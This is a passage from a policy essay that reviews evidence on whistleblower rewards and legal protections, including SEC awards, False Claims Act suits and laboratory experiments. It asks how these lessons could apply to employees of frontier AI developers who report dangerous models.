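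Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the recent figures suggest that the SEC has become stingier. Wang quotes Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, arguing that only large awards attract senior executives. That is reasonable, since executives have more pay to lose. But we can't tell from average awards whether the SEC has become less generous, because each award is a percentage of what the agency collects. The average falls when sanctions shrink, even if every claimant receives the maximum 30%.

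The amount the SEC collects in sanctions may well limit future awards. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, of which it treated $235 million as already satisfied in a separate case. If it collected the remaining $860 million, and whistleblowers' tips had led to all of it, the most it could award would be 30 percent, or $258 million. The agency brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026, down from 583 in fiscal 2024. An employee deciding whether to report has to guess how active the agency will be several years later, under leaders who may have different priorities.

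A crude estimate of the average expected award, p·A in the reporter's decision, is the money awarded in a year divided by the number of tips received, excluding those from the two prolific senders. It was about $55,000 per tip in fiscal 2023, $23,000 in 2024 and $4,000 in 2025. An insider with documents about a large fraud can expect far more than the average tipster. But even a 2% chance of $1.25 million is worth only $25,000, much less than a year's pay for most people who would have such documents.

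### Winners who first told their employer

When the SEC was writing its rules, companies worried that awards would lead employees to bypass internal hotlines. The SEC's annual reports for fiscal 2014 to 2021 suggest that most winners had not done so. Depending on the year, roughly 75 to 85% of the winners who were current or former employees had first raised the matter internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. The figure therefore includes some people who never reported internally.

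The figure also covers only award winners who had worked for the company they reported. It excludes employees whose tips did not lead to an award. Most importantly, it excludes everyone whose employer fixed the problem after an internal report, because those people had no reason to go to the SEC.

The SEC's figure could be the same whether hotlines work well or not at all. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud to their companies' hotlines and the companies deal properly with 900 of the reports. The other 100 employees go to the SEC, along with 25 who never tried a hotline, so 80% of the SEC's tipsters reported internally first. If instead only 100 employees use the hotlines, every company ignores them, and all 100 go to the SEC with the same 25 others, the share is still 80%.

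It does fit the surveys Iwasaki cites, in which most whistleblowers go to their employer first. It suggests that an outside award and an internal hotline can operate together, with the award mainly attracting people the hotline has failed. To find out whether awards draw reports away from hotlines, researchers would have to compare hotline use with and without an award on offer.

### Whether whistleblowers and awards make a difference

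In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) tested whether whistleblowers help the authorities. They used government records to identify which US enforcement actions for misleading financial statements involved an employee whistleblower. Those cases ended in higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives. In an earlier draft, the average company's penalty was about $90 million higher and prison sentences were around two years longer. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

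Whistleblowers may be more common in serious cases because a large fraud involves more people and troubles them more. Statistical controls for the size and type of fraud reduce this problem but cannot capture everything a potential whistleblower would know. The quicker start to proceedings is harder to explain this way, since large, complicated frauds should normally take longer to investigate. The study is therefore good evidence that inside information helps regulators. But because most of its cases predate the SEC program, it provides little evidence about whether paying for information produces more of it.

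Berger and Lee (2022) studied the program itself in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* The program covered all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. They instead used state laws to form a partial comparison group. Before 2010, some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, and accounting fraud at a company could count if a state pension fund held its shares. Dodd-Frank should therefore have changed less for those companies than for others.

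Berger and Lee found that, after the law, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by roughly 10 to 20% among the newly exposed companies relative to those already exposed. If the comparison is sound, this probably understates the law's effect, because Dodd-Frank also offered larger and more certain awards to employees of the companies already exposed. The main risk is that the two groups differed in some other way that affected fraud after the financial crisis. For instance, state pension funds tend to hold large, established companies, which may have recovered differently.

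Counting awards would understate the value of deterrence of this size, because it would prevent fraud at companies that never appear in any SEC case. But it may not carry over to AI safety. A developer that honestly believes its model is safe has no misconduct to stop, unlike an executive who falsifies accounts knowing that it is illegal.

### Agreements that silence employees

An award is of little use to an employee who has signed a promise not to talk. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can violate the rule even if nobody has tried to enforce the agreement. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed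 the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had found no instance of KBR stopping anyone from talking to the agency.

Penalties later grew, and in January 2024 a securities arm of JPMorgan paid $18 million over agreements that kept clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. Hueston Hennigan's *Zaccaro and Kohli Publish Article on SEC Whistleblower Protections* describes a series of similar cases. In 2024, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's agreements.

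This rule protects people without requiring anyone to prove retaliation. The SEC can act on the wording of a contract alone, before anyone has lost a job. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, and gives no right to tell another body or the public about a dangerous model.

### Retaliation claims in court

Employees who suffer retaliation can rely on two federal laws, which differ in who has to have received the report.

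| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have received the report | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC |
| First step | A complaint to the Labor Department | A lawsuit in federal court |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
| Compensation for lost pay | The amount lost, with interest | Twice the amount lost, with interest |

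The entry for the SEC in the last column comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2018. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He had missed the deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, although he had not told the SEC. The Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has done so.

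The ruling gives employees a reason to go outside early. Someone who uses only the hotline is covered by the weaker law and has about six months to bring a claim, while someone who also sends the report to the SEC can seek double back pay and has years to sue. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) says the decision probably contributed to that year's record number of tips. Tips rose by about 18%, from 4,484 to 5,282, then fell slightly the next year. One year's rise is weak evidence, particularly as the SEC also made some very large awards in fiscal 2018. The law now disadvantages employees who trust the internal channel and wait for it to work, even though companies say they want such employees.

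*Murray v. UBS* (2024) made claims under Sarbanes-Oxley easier to win. Trevor Murray's job at the bank UBS was to write independent research on mortgage-backed securities. He told a supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favour, and the bank dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS intended to retaliate.

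The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This removes much of the difficulty of proving a manager's motive. But in February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court overturned the verdict again, this time over the wording of the jury instructions.

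*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. These percentages leave out settlements, and employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims, so more than 3.6% of complainants got something. Moberly also found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof, so many of the losing complaints may have been true.

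Congress has since doubled the time allowed for a complaint from 90 to 180 days, and *Murray* should also help, so the rate today may be higher. It would have to be much higher before an employee could rely on the law to cover losses from retaliation. A 5% chance of recovering a $500,000 loss reduces the expected cost of retaliation by only 5%, before legal fees. Sarbanes-Oxley also mainly covers listed companies and their contractors, so it does little for staff at privately held AI developers.

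## Lawsuits under the US False Claims Act

The SEC decides whether to act on a tip, and a tipster whose information it ignores gets no award. The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets people who know of fraud against the federal government sue the company themselves. Congress passed the law in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the Union army (Baker 2026, *The Joker's Wild*) and greatly strengthened it in 1986. Companies that knowingly make false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

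Employers usually gain from the fraud the Act covers, so its record is more relevant to frontier AI than figures on theft from employers. But the Act covers an AI developer only where federal money is involved, so it would normally not apply to a dangerous model sold only to the public. A developer might violate the Act by telling a defence agency that a model had passed tests the contract required, when nobody had run them. The Justice Department already uses the Act against contractors who knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements, so poor protection of model weights could also violate it if a federal contract required better.

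### From sealed complaint to payment

The person who sues, known as the relator, files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret and only the government receives a copy. The seal lasts 60 days, but a judge can extend it, and investigations typically take months or years. The Justice Department then decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case; otherwise, the relator can continue alone on the government's behalf.

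A relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30% if it declines, according to an explainer by PolicyRisk. On a $20 million recovery, that is $3 million to $5 million if the government joins and $5 million to $6 million if it declines. The larger share compensates relators for the extra cost and risk of continuing alone.

Keeping a suit secret for a long time does limited harm when it concerns an inflated bill, but a dangerous product could stay on sale the whole time. The Justice Department has tried to speed up cases about state-administered benefits. Under a May 2026 memo, described by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it reviews new suits of this kind within 60 to 120 days.

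The government can also end a suit it has declined to join. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one such dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (opinion by Willett, 2026). Ventavia ran three of the sites at which Pfizer tested its COVID-19 vaccine. Brook Jackson, a regional director there for about two weeks in 2020, repeatedly told supervisors about breaches of the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrolment. Jackson then contacted the US drug regulator, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

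Jackson sued, alleging that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data. The government first declined to join the suit, then intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The Act protects efforts to stop fraud against the government, and the trial court held that she had not adequately alleged that she made such efforts or that Ventavia knew of them. An engineer who tells a manager that a model is unsafe, without mentioning any false claim to the government, could face the same problem.

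### How much money the suits recover

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* cover every year since Congress strengthened the law. The recoveries they list are settlements and court judgments, including some that companies have not yet paid.

| | Fiscal 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| All recoveries | $6.9 billion | $85.7 billion |
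| Recoveries from qui tam suits | $5.3 billion (78%) | $61.0 billion (71%) |
| Of these, government joined | $3.1 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Of these, government declined | $2.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Awards to relators | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

The 2025 figure for declined suits is misleading. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* points out that the total includes judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, both under appeal. Without them, declined suits brought in about $400 million, or 12% of qui tam recoveries, close to their long-run share of 13%. Excluding the two judgments also lowers the qui tam share of all recoveries that year from 78% to 69%.

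Whistleblowers' suits bring in roughly 70% of the money. This figure counts dollars rather than cases, so one huge case can outweigh hundreds of small ones, and it isn't a surfaced share in the usual sense. It is also somewhat too high for earlier years, because until October 2019 the Justice Department's totals left out cases that local federal prosecutors handled separately without a whistleblower.

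Most fraud against the government is probably missing from these statistics. Baker cites an official estimate that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion to fraud each year. The $5.3 billion recovered through qui tam suits in 2025 is between 1% and 2.3% of that. The share of losses exposed may be even lower, since a recovery can include up to three times the loss.

The number of new suits almost doubled between fiscal 2022 and 2025, from 660 to 1,297. Of the 637 additional suits, 551 concerned neither health care nor defence. TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, thinks the department attributes the growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud. Data miners may be right, but they have no inside knowledge, and government lawyers have to check their claims as well.

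Awards since 1986 average about $546,000 across all suits, far above the SEC's average of $4,000 to $55,000 per tip in recent years. This is partly because a suit takes far more effort than a tip. A relator normally needs a lawyer and enough detail for the claim to survive in court, which deters many people with weak claims before the government has to review them.

### Whether a declined suit is a false report

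A declined suit may still rest on a true report, because the government can decline when the sum is small, the department lacks staff, or the evidence is too thin to prove something that really happened. Declined suits have brought in $7.9 billion, so many of them had enough substance to win in court or persuade the company to settle.

A dismissal also doesn't prove that the claims were false. No court held a trial on whether Jackson's account of the vaccine data was accurate. The government said it was wrong, and it may well have been, but the appeals court only had to decide whether the government was entitled to end the case. It would also be a mistake to assume that the claims are true in every suit the government joins. Companies often settle without admitting anything, and the Justice Department describes most of the claims in its list of 2025 settlements as allegations only.

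Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that only 30% of qui tam suits ended in a settlement, which they said raised the concern that rewards attract many meritless claims. If every settled suit were true, at most 70% of suits would be false. The actual share is probably much lower, because some true claims fail for lack of proof. But even if only half of the unsettled suits were false, they would make up 35% of all suits, a substantial burden for investigators.

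### Employees who exposed fraud in health care and elsewhere

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) comes closest to directly comparing reporting with and without rewards. It starts with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the sample should include nearly every fraud big enough to affect the price, along with many baseless claims.

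To remove baseless claims, Dyck and colleagues kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and a few special types, such as cases against the underwriters of share offerings. From the remaining 230, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong. The 216 cases left are still only alleged frauds.

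For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure of Enron, although the press called the executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. The table combines their figures with some that Whistleblowers Blog reported from the same study.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
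|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 6.6% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

These percentages fit a total of 152 frauds rather than 216, probably because the calculation excludes frauds that companies disclosed themselves. The SEC's 6.6% cannot be a share of 216, since 14 cases would be 6.5% and 15 would be 6.9%. If the total is 152, employees exposed 26 frauds, or 12% of all 216.

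Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in all other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so an employee who reported fraud there could often file a qui tam suit. Someone who exposed inflated profits at a retailer generally could not, and the SEC program did not yet exist. Both groups worked for large US companies over the same period, and the researchers used the same method to decide who had exposed each fraud. The difference was significant at the 1% level and remained after they controlled for other industry characteristics.

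However, these percentages represent only 7 of 17 frauds in health care and 19 of 135 elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the health care figure runs from roughly 22% to 64%, so the effect could be modest or very large.

Health care also differs from other industries in ways that controls may not capture. False billing leaves patient records that many employees can see, whereas a few people in a finance department can hide manipulated accounts. Nurses and doctors also have professional duties to patients, which may give them a stronger moral motive to report.

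The study compares shares of exposed frauds, so the employee share also depends on how many frauds other people expose. Suppose employees expose 7 frauds in each of two industries. If other people expose 10 in the first and 43 in the second, the employee shares are 41% and 14%. Journalists and short-sellers may be worse at spotting false medical bills than false accounts. The comparison still makes it fairly likely that rewards increase reporting, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

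The study also does not compare a company hotline with an outside reward, since health care employees could have both. Like the SEC's figures on award winners, it leaves out problems that companies fixed after an internal report.

Of the named employees who exposed cases, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed because of the report. The employee was not individually identified in 45% of the cases that employees exposed, so if there were 26 such cases, only about 14 involved a named person. The 82% figure also relies on what these employees alleged. Still, they were at the centre of well-known scandals, and many said they would not report again. The successful qui tam relators in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each, which few people deciding whether to report could reasonably expect.

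Dyck and colleagues also found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection from retaliation had led more employees to come forward. That may mean money matters more than legal protection, but the data end in 2004, only two years after the law passed.

### What happened when expected payments rose

Comparisons between industries always leave some doubt about what else differs. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) instead uses appeals court decisions that increased what a whistleblower could expect to earn from a suit under the same law. An appeals court's ruling binds only the lower courts in its region, so such decisions can raise expected payments in some states but not in others. The paper's data covered more than 5,000 suits, according to the law firm Waters Kraus.

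Higher expected payments led to more suits, and the government investigated for longer. It also joined a larger percentage of suits, and a larger percentage ended in settlement. If the extra money had attracted mostly weak claims, both percentages would have fallen.

Suppose 30 of every 100 suits used to settle, and higher payments bring in 20 more suits and raise the settlement rate to a third, so that 40 of 120 settle. If the original 100 suits still settle at the old rate, 10 of the 20 extra suits settled, which is a better rate than before. But some of the original suits that would have failed may now settle, because lawyers who expect a larger fee may prepare every case more thoroughly. Even then, the results count against the idea that larger rewards mainly bring in false reports. An earlier version of the health care study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), likewise concluded that rewards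 helped detection "without increasing frivolous suits".

This evidence concerns increases in an existing reward, in a system where filing a weak suit takes time and money. It provides little evidence about a program that accepts tips through a web form, or about claims that nobody can resolve by checking invoices. The number of false reports can also rise even when the settlement percentage rises. In the invented example, unsettled suits rose from 70 to 80, and the government still had to examine all of them.

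Rewards may also affect whether people try the internal hotline first. Dey and colleagues (2019) found that only half of relators had reported internally before going to the government, compared with 75 to 85% of employees who won SEC awards. The groups differ, since the relators include people whose suits failed. People were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Relators who skipped the hotline therefore often had good reason to, although some well-run companies presumably lost a chance to fix a problem early.

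In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (2019), Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos traced the careers of up to 1,168 relators through court papers, background checks and a professional networking site. According to the paper, relators could expect about $140,000, which helped to make up for lost income. The average from the government's totals is much higher, at $546,000, probably because a few enormous awards pull it up. The paper describes the career damage as less severe than earlier research had found. That research mostly concerned famous cases, whereas many relators attract little publicity. However, a networking site can miss people who left their profession and stopped updating their profile, so the true damage may be greater.

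### The constitutional challenge

Companies facing qui tam suits have argued that such suits are unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and it sets rules for appointing federal officers. A relator pursues the government's claim without being appointed. In 2024 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, accepted the appointments argument in *Zafirov*, a health care case. Miller & Chevalier explains that she was the first judge to strike down the qui tam provisions on that ground, and that she drew on concerns three Supreme Court justices had noted.

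A federal appeals court unanimously reversed the decision on 1 September 2026. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the court held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing" position. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge. But the ruling left the arguments about presidential power open, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that the case has returned to the Florida court so that the court can consider them.

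Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuit appeals courts, according to Dinsmore. The Supreme Court most often takes a case when appeals courts disagree. They currently agree, so Ropes & Gray expects the September ruling to delay a final answer. Meanwhile, qui tam suits continue as before.

The government's power to dismiss suits supports the argument that the law is constitutional, because it leaves the executive branch in control. The same power makes the law less dependable for reporters whose claims embarrass the government, as Jackson's did. An award program like the SEC's, in which the agency brings every case, avoids this constitutional problem.

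### Smaller payments, made sooner

A reporter who loses a job needs money long before most reward programs pay. On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. The department can pay around the time prosecutors file charges, without waiting for a conviction or for any money to be recovered. Tipsters remain eligible for larger awards if their information later leads to large penalties.

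The program covers health care offences and fraud on specified government programs, with priority for areas such as hospices and day care. The Treasury has committed $25 million to it over an initial three years, but the Justice Department has not specified how much is for awards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026). If all of it went to awards, it would pay for about 830 to 2,500 tips. President Trump described an uncapped payment of 1% of the money recovered, but the published rules contain no such payment and leave every award to the department's discretion.

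Baker accepts that delay is a problem for whistleblowers but argues that the new program largely duplicates existing ones and will be less transparent. Its payments are also too small to persuade most well-paid professionals to risk their careers. A day-care worker who sees false attendance records might come forward for $20,000, while an engineer with several hundred thousand dollars of unvested shares probably wouldn't.

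Unlike a percentage award, a fixed sum does not depend on a penalty. The Justice Department's fixed-sum program still requires a crime, but a similar program for AI insiders could pay once independent experts had confirmed a serious danger, even if no law had been broken.

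## Experiments on rewards, protection and false reports

Records of real cases cover only wrongdoing that somebody discovered and reports that somebody made. The court rulings that raised qui tam payments solve part of this problem, but they can't show how many people knew of a fraud and said nothing, or whether a reward changed people's behaviour in cases that would have attracted whistleblowers anyway. In an experiment, researchers can set up the wrongdoing, offer a reward to some participants and not others, and record every choice, including silence. But the participants are often students playing for a few dollars.

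### Paying people to report a manager

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment with 471 students in California. Some played members of the public, and the rest worked in small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by "breaking the law", which cost each of six members of the public $1. The employees received part of the fund, so they gained from the crime. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward, which left them with a net gain of $2.50.

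The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the crime cost it money, and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees who chose to report.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
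| Public aware of its losses, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Across all the conditions, about 17% of employees reported without a reward and 46% with one. The reward worked well even when the public could judge the whistleblower. Butler and his co-authors had expected payment to weaken people's moral reasons for acting in that case, because someone who takes money may look greedy. Opponents of rewards often argue that payment has this effect, known as crowding out.

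The reward made no difference when the public knew about its losses but could not respond. Butler and his co-authors suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive here, but they did not design the experiment to test that. The percentages are consistent with 5 of 22 employees without the reward and 5 of 24 with it, so the result needs repeating with more people.

The experiment provides no evidence about false reports, since employees could report only guilty managers. It also provides little evidence about deterrence, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Abbink and Wu (2017), reviewed by Butler and colleagues, tested deterrence directly and found that rewards and amnesty strongly deterred bribery between people who dealt with each other once, but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Colleagues at a company are closer to the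 second situation.

### When payment puts people off

Offering payment can discourage reports that would hurt a colleague. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Fiorin offered money to some of them at random, and separately varied whether the reports seemed likely to have consequences. Among employees who had seen examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, those offered money were less willing to report. Fiorin attributes this to people's dislike of taking money for harming others. An engineer might likewise dislike being paid to report a teammate who skipped a test, but mind less if the report concerned a decision by senior management.

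The effect of a reward may also depend on how serious the wrongdoing seems. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, used survey experiments to compare rewards, protection from retaliation, a legal duty to report, and liability for failing to report. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they concluded that a reward may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when wrongdoing offends people's ethics. A duty to report may be enough in those cases, whereas money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor.

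In theory, a small reward could be worse than none, because it might crowd out the moral motive without covering what the reporter stands to lose. The evidence is mixed. The $5 reward in California usually worked, and an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016) also found that modest rewards increased reporting. In a study of recycling by Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson (2022), crowding out was strongest for medium-sized rewards. But people lose little by recycling, so that study is weak evidence about what size of award would persuade someone to risk a career.

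A reward program may also discourage reports that don't qualify for payment. In *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) found that in some contexts people were less likely to report under a reward program than with no program. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains that once people think of reporting as a way to earn money, they may be less likely to report something that earns nothing. Many frauds don't qualify for an SEC reward because they fall below its $1 million threshold. An AI program that paid only for reports of lawbreaking could similarly discourage reports of dangers that break no law.

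### Protection and knowingly false reports

Legal protection can also tempt people to lie. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could invent an accusation, because the employer may then be unable to dismiss them. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which employees differed in productivity. When protection led to false reports, a report became weaker evidence of wrongdoing, and more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations. In the precision formula, protection had raised r0 as well as r1.

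An experiment at the University of Hamburg, published in 2025, shows how large this effect can be. In it, 147 students played in groups of three. A manager could embezzle money, which gave the manager 50 points and took 90 from a third person. The employee decided both whether to report a guilty manager and whether to report an innocent one. Any report led to an investigation, which took 10 points from the manager and always revealed the truth. The manager could also either invest in the employee or take up to 30 points from them.

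Under immunity, the manager could not take anything from an employee who had reported, even if the report was false. Under anonymity, the manager learned of the report only after deciding whether to invest or take points. The last row of the table is calculated from the other three.

| | No protection | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report a guilty manager | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
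| Employees who would report an innocent manager | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
| Reports that were true | 79% | 64% | 47% | 13% |

With both kinds of protection, roughly seven out of eight reports were false, partly because more employees lied but mainly because fewer managers embezzled. If 41% of managers had still embezzled, about 53% of the reports would have been true.

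Protection may still have been worthwhile. Under the experiment's payoffs, embezzlement and investigations together cost each group an average of about 14 points a round without protection and 7 with both kinds. The false reports did little damage because investigations were cheap and always accurate. But this calculation leaves out the effect on trust. Managers invested in their employees in only 17% of rounds with both kinds of protection, compared with 34% under anonymity alone.

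The 54% is probably much higher than it would be in a real workplace. The students faced no penalty for lying, and immunity covered even reports that the investigation had shown to be false. Real laws often protect only people who reasonably believe what they report. The rounds without immunity also always came first, so some students may have lied more in later rounds because they had learned how the game worked.

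### Rewards for outside reports and the use of internal channels

A reward for telling a regulator might also discourage people from telling their employer. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked US adults to imagine discovering that a car company was selling vehicles with illegal emissions. They could report internally at once, but gathering enough evidence for the authorities might take a month. If the company fixed the problem in the meantime, they would lose the chance of a reward.

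Iwasaki also measured how much weight participants gave to other people's welfare. Of those who gave it considerable weight, 61% said they would report internally whatever the reward for going outside, compared with 45.5% of those who mainly considered their own interests. These results suggest that for a large enough reward, around 40 to 55% of people might not warn their employer first. That gives some support to the fear that rewards will undermine internal reporting, though Iwasaki considers it unjustified. A month's delay could be long enough for a company to release a dangerous AI model.

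Of the participants who would not have reported to the authorities without a reward, 73% said they would for $200,000. These answers probably overstate what people would do, because it is much easier to say you would report than to do it. In the same survey, 81% of the more altruistic group and 64% of the others said they would probably report to the authorities, whereas only 17% of the unpaid employees in California chose to report when it cost them $2.50, although the two situations differ in many ways.

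### The dispute over floods of false reports

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament against rewarding whistleblowers in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). They warned that rewards might attract opportunists and people passing on rumours, which could damage innocent people's reputations. They also worried that some people might lure others into crimes to report them, and that courts would distrust witnesses who stood to gain. They found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports.

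The regulators based this mainly on conversations. In autumn 2013 they visited US agencies, lawyers and a whistleblower support group, and one of their staff worked temporarily at the SEC. The agencies said they had seen no significant increase in the number or quality of reports. In the UK, the regulators consulted the British Bankers' Association and organisations representing whistleblowers, all of which opposed rewards.

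The note cites no academic research on whether rewards work, although Dyck and colleagues had published their comparison of health care with other industries four years earlier. It gives no count of malicious reports. The regulators' fear of a flood of bad reports is hard to reconcile with what the US agencies told them, since a flood would have increased the total. The SEC program was about two years old at the time of the visit, too new to judge either way.

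The regulators had a stronger argument that rewards would reach very few people. Less than 1% of the whistleblowing cases they handled led to a financial penalty, so awards paid out of penalties would have given nothing to nearly everyone who reported. The Financial Conduct Authority's recorded cases had also grown by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without any rewards.

Nyreröd recalls in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* that the note made the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo furious, and that Spagnolo asked Nyreröd, then an employee, to collect evidence for a reply. This led to their review *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), which argues that many claims about rewards, including some by important institutions, have no empirical support or contradict independent research. The review used data from US reward programs. According to Iwasaki's summary, it found that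 well-designed rewards can bring in more and better reports with little trouble from false claims.

In a second article, *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo add newer evidence that rewards deter wrongdoing. One study found that a reward program in Israel deterred tax evasion. Another, by Leder-Luis (2020), combined records of whistleblowers' lawsuits with claims to Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and found that the lawsuits deterred fraud.

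Nyreröd and Spagnolo's claim that rewards help to expose and deter wrongdoing is much better supported than the opposing view. Their evidence on false reports is less complete, because deterrence studies don't count false reports and the SEC doesn't publish a figure. Two people sent the SEC thousands of tips, which shows that floods of tips can happen. Spagnolo also co-wrote the California experiment and the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, so these sources are not fully independent.

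Campaigners challenged the UK note again in 2018. Woods (2018), in *Letter from Sam Woods Response to BOE Letter*, replied as head of the Prudential Regulation Authority that views on rewards vary with local norms. Woods added that fines and recoveries are the wrong measure of the authority's whistleblowing rules, which aimed to make people feel able to speak up anonymously and without fear, but did not defend the earlier claim about the lack of evidence. FREE Policy Briefs criticises how the regulators protected whistleblowers in practice, because they fined a chief executive only £642,000, a small fraction of that year's pay, for trying to identify a whistleblower.

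### From small stakes to a disputed safety test

Real whistleblowers risk far more than $2.50. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports retaliation in 57 to 67% of cases and career damage in 43 to 57%. The California reward was certain and worth twice the cost of reporting. A program with a 10% chance of paying would have to offer $10 million to match that ratio in expected value for an engineer who expects to lose $500,000. The experiments make it likely that money increases reporting, but they can't show how large an award for AI staff should be.

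Public opinion could also discourage AI staff from reporting. In the California experiment, letting the public judge whistleblowers reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public did not know it had been harmed. People may react similarly to a warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone, which is a reason to keep the reporter's name confidential.

Participants in the California and Hamburg experiments knew for certain when a manager had broken the rules, but Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested a less certain situation, in which an employee suspects misconduct and has to decide whether to tell the company. They compared cash with a prosocial reward, which benefits other people instead of the reporter. The prosocial reward made people more likely to report than no reward did, and was no less effective than cash. An AI company could offer something similar, such as a donation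 to charity, without giving staff a personal financial reason to exaggerate.

However, the reporter's motive does not determine whether a technical concern is correct. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in tests of 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. An engineer who honestly reports every warning will be right only about 19% of the time, and investigators might start ignoring the reports. If a better test reduced the rate of warnings in safe models to 2%, the engineer would be right about 70% of the time.

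## Hospitals, nuclear plants and aviation: safety reports without rewards

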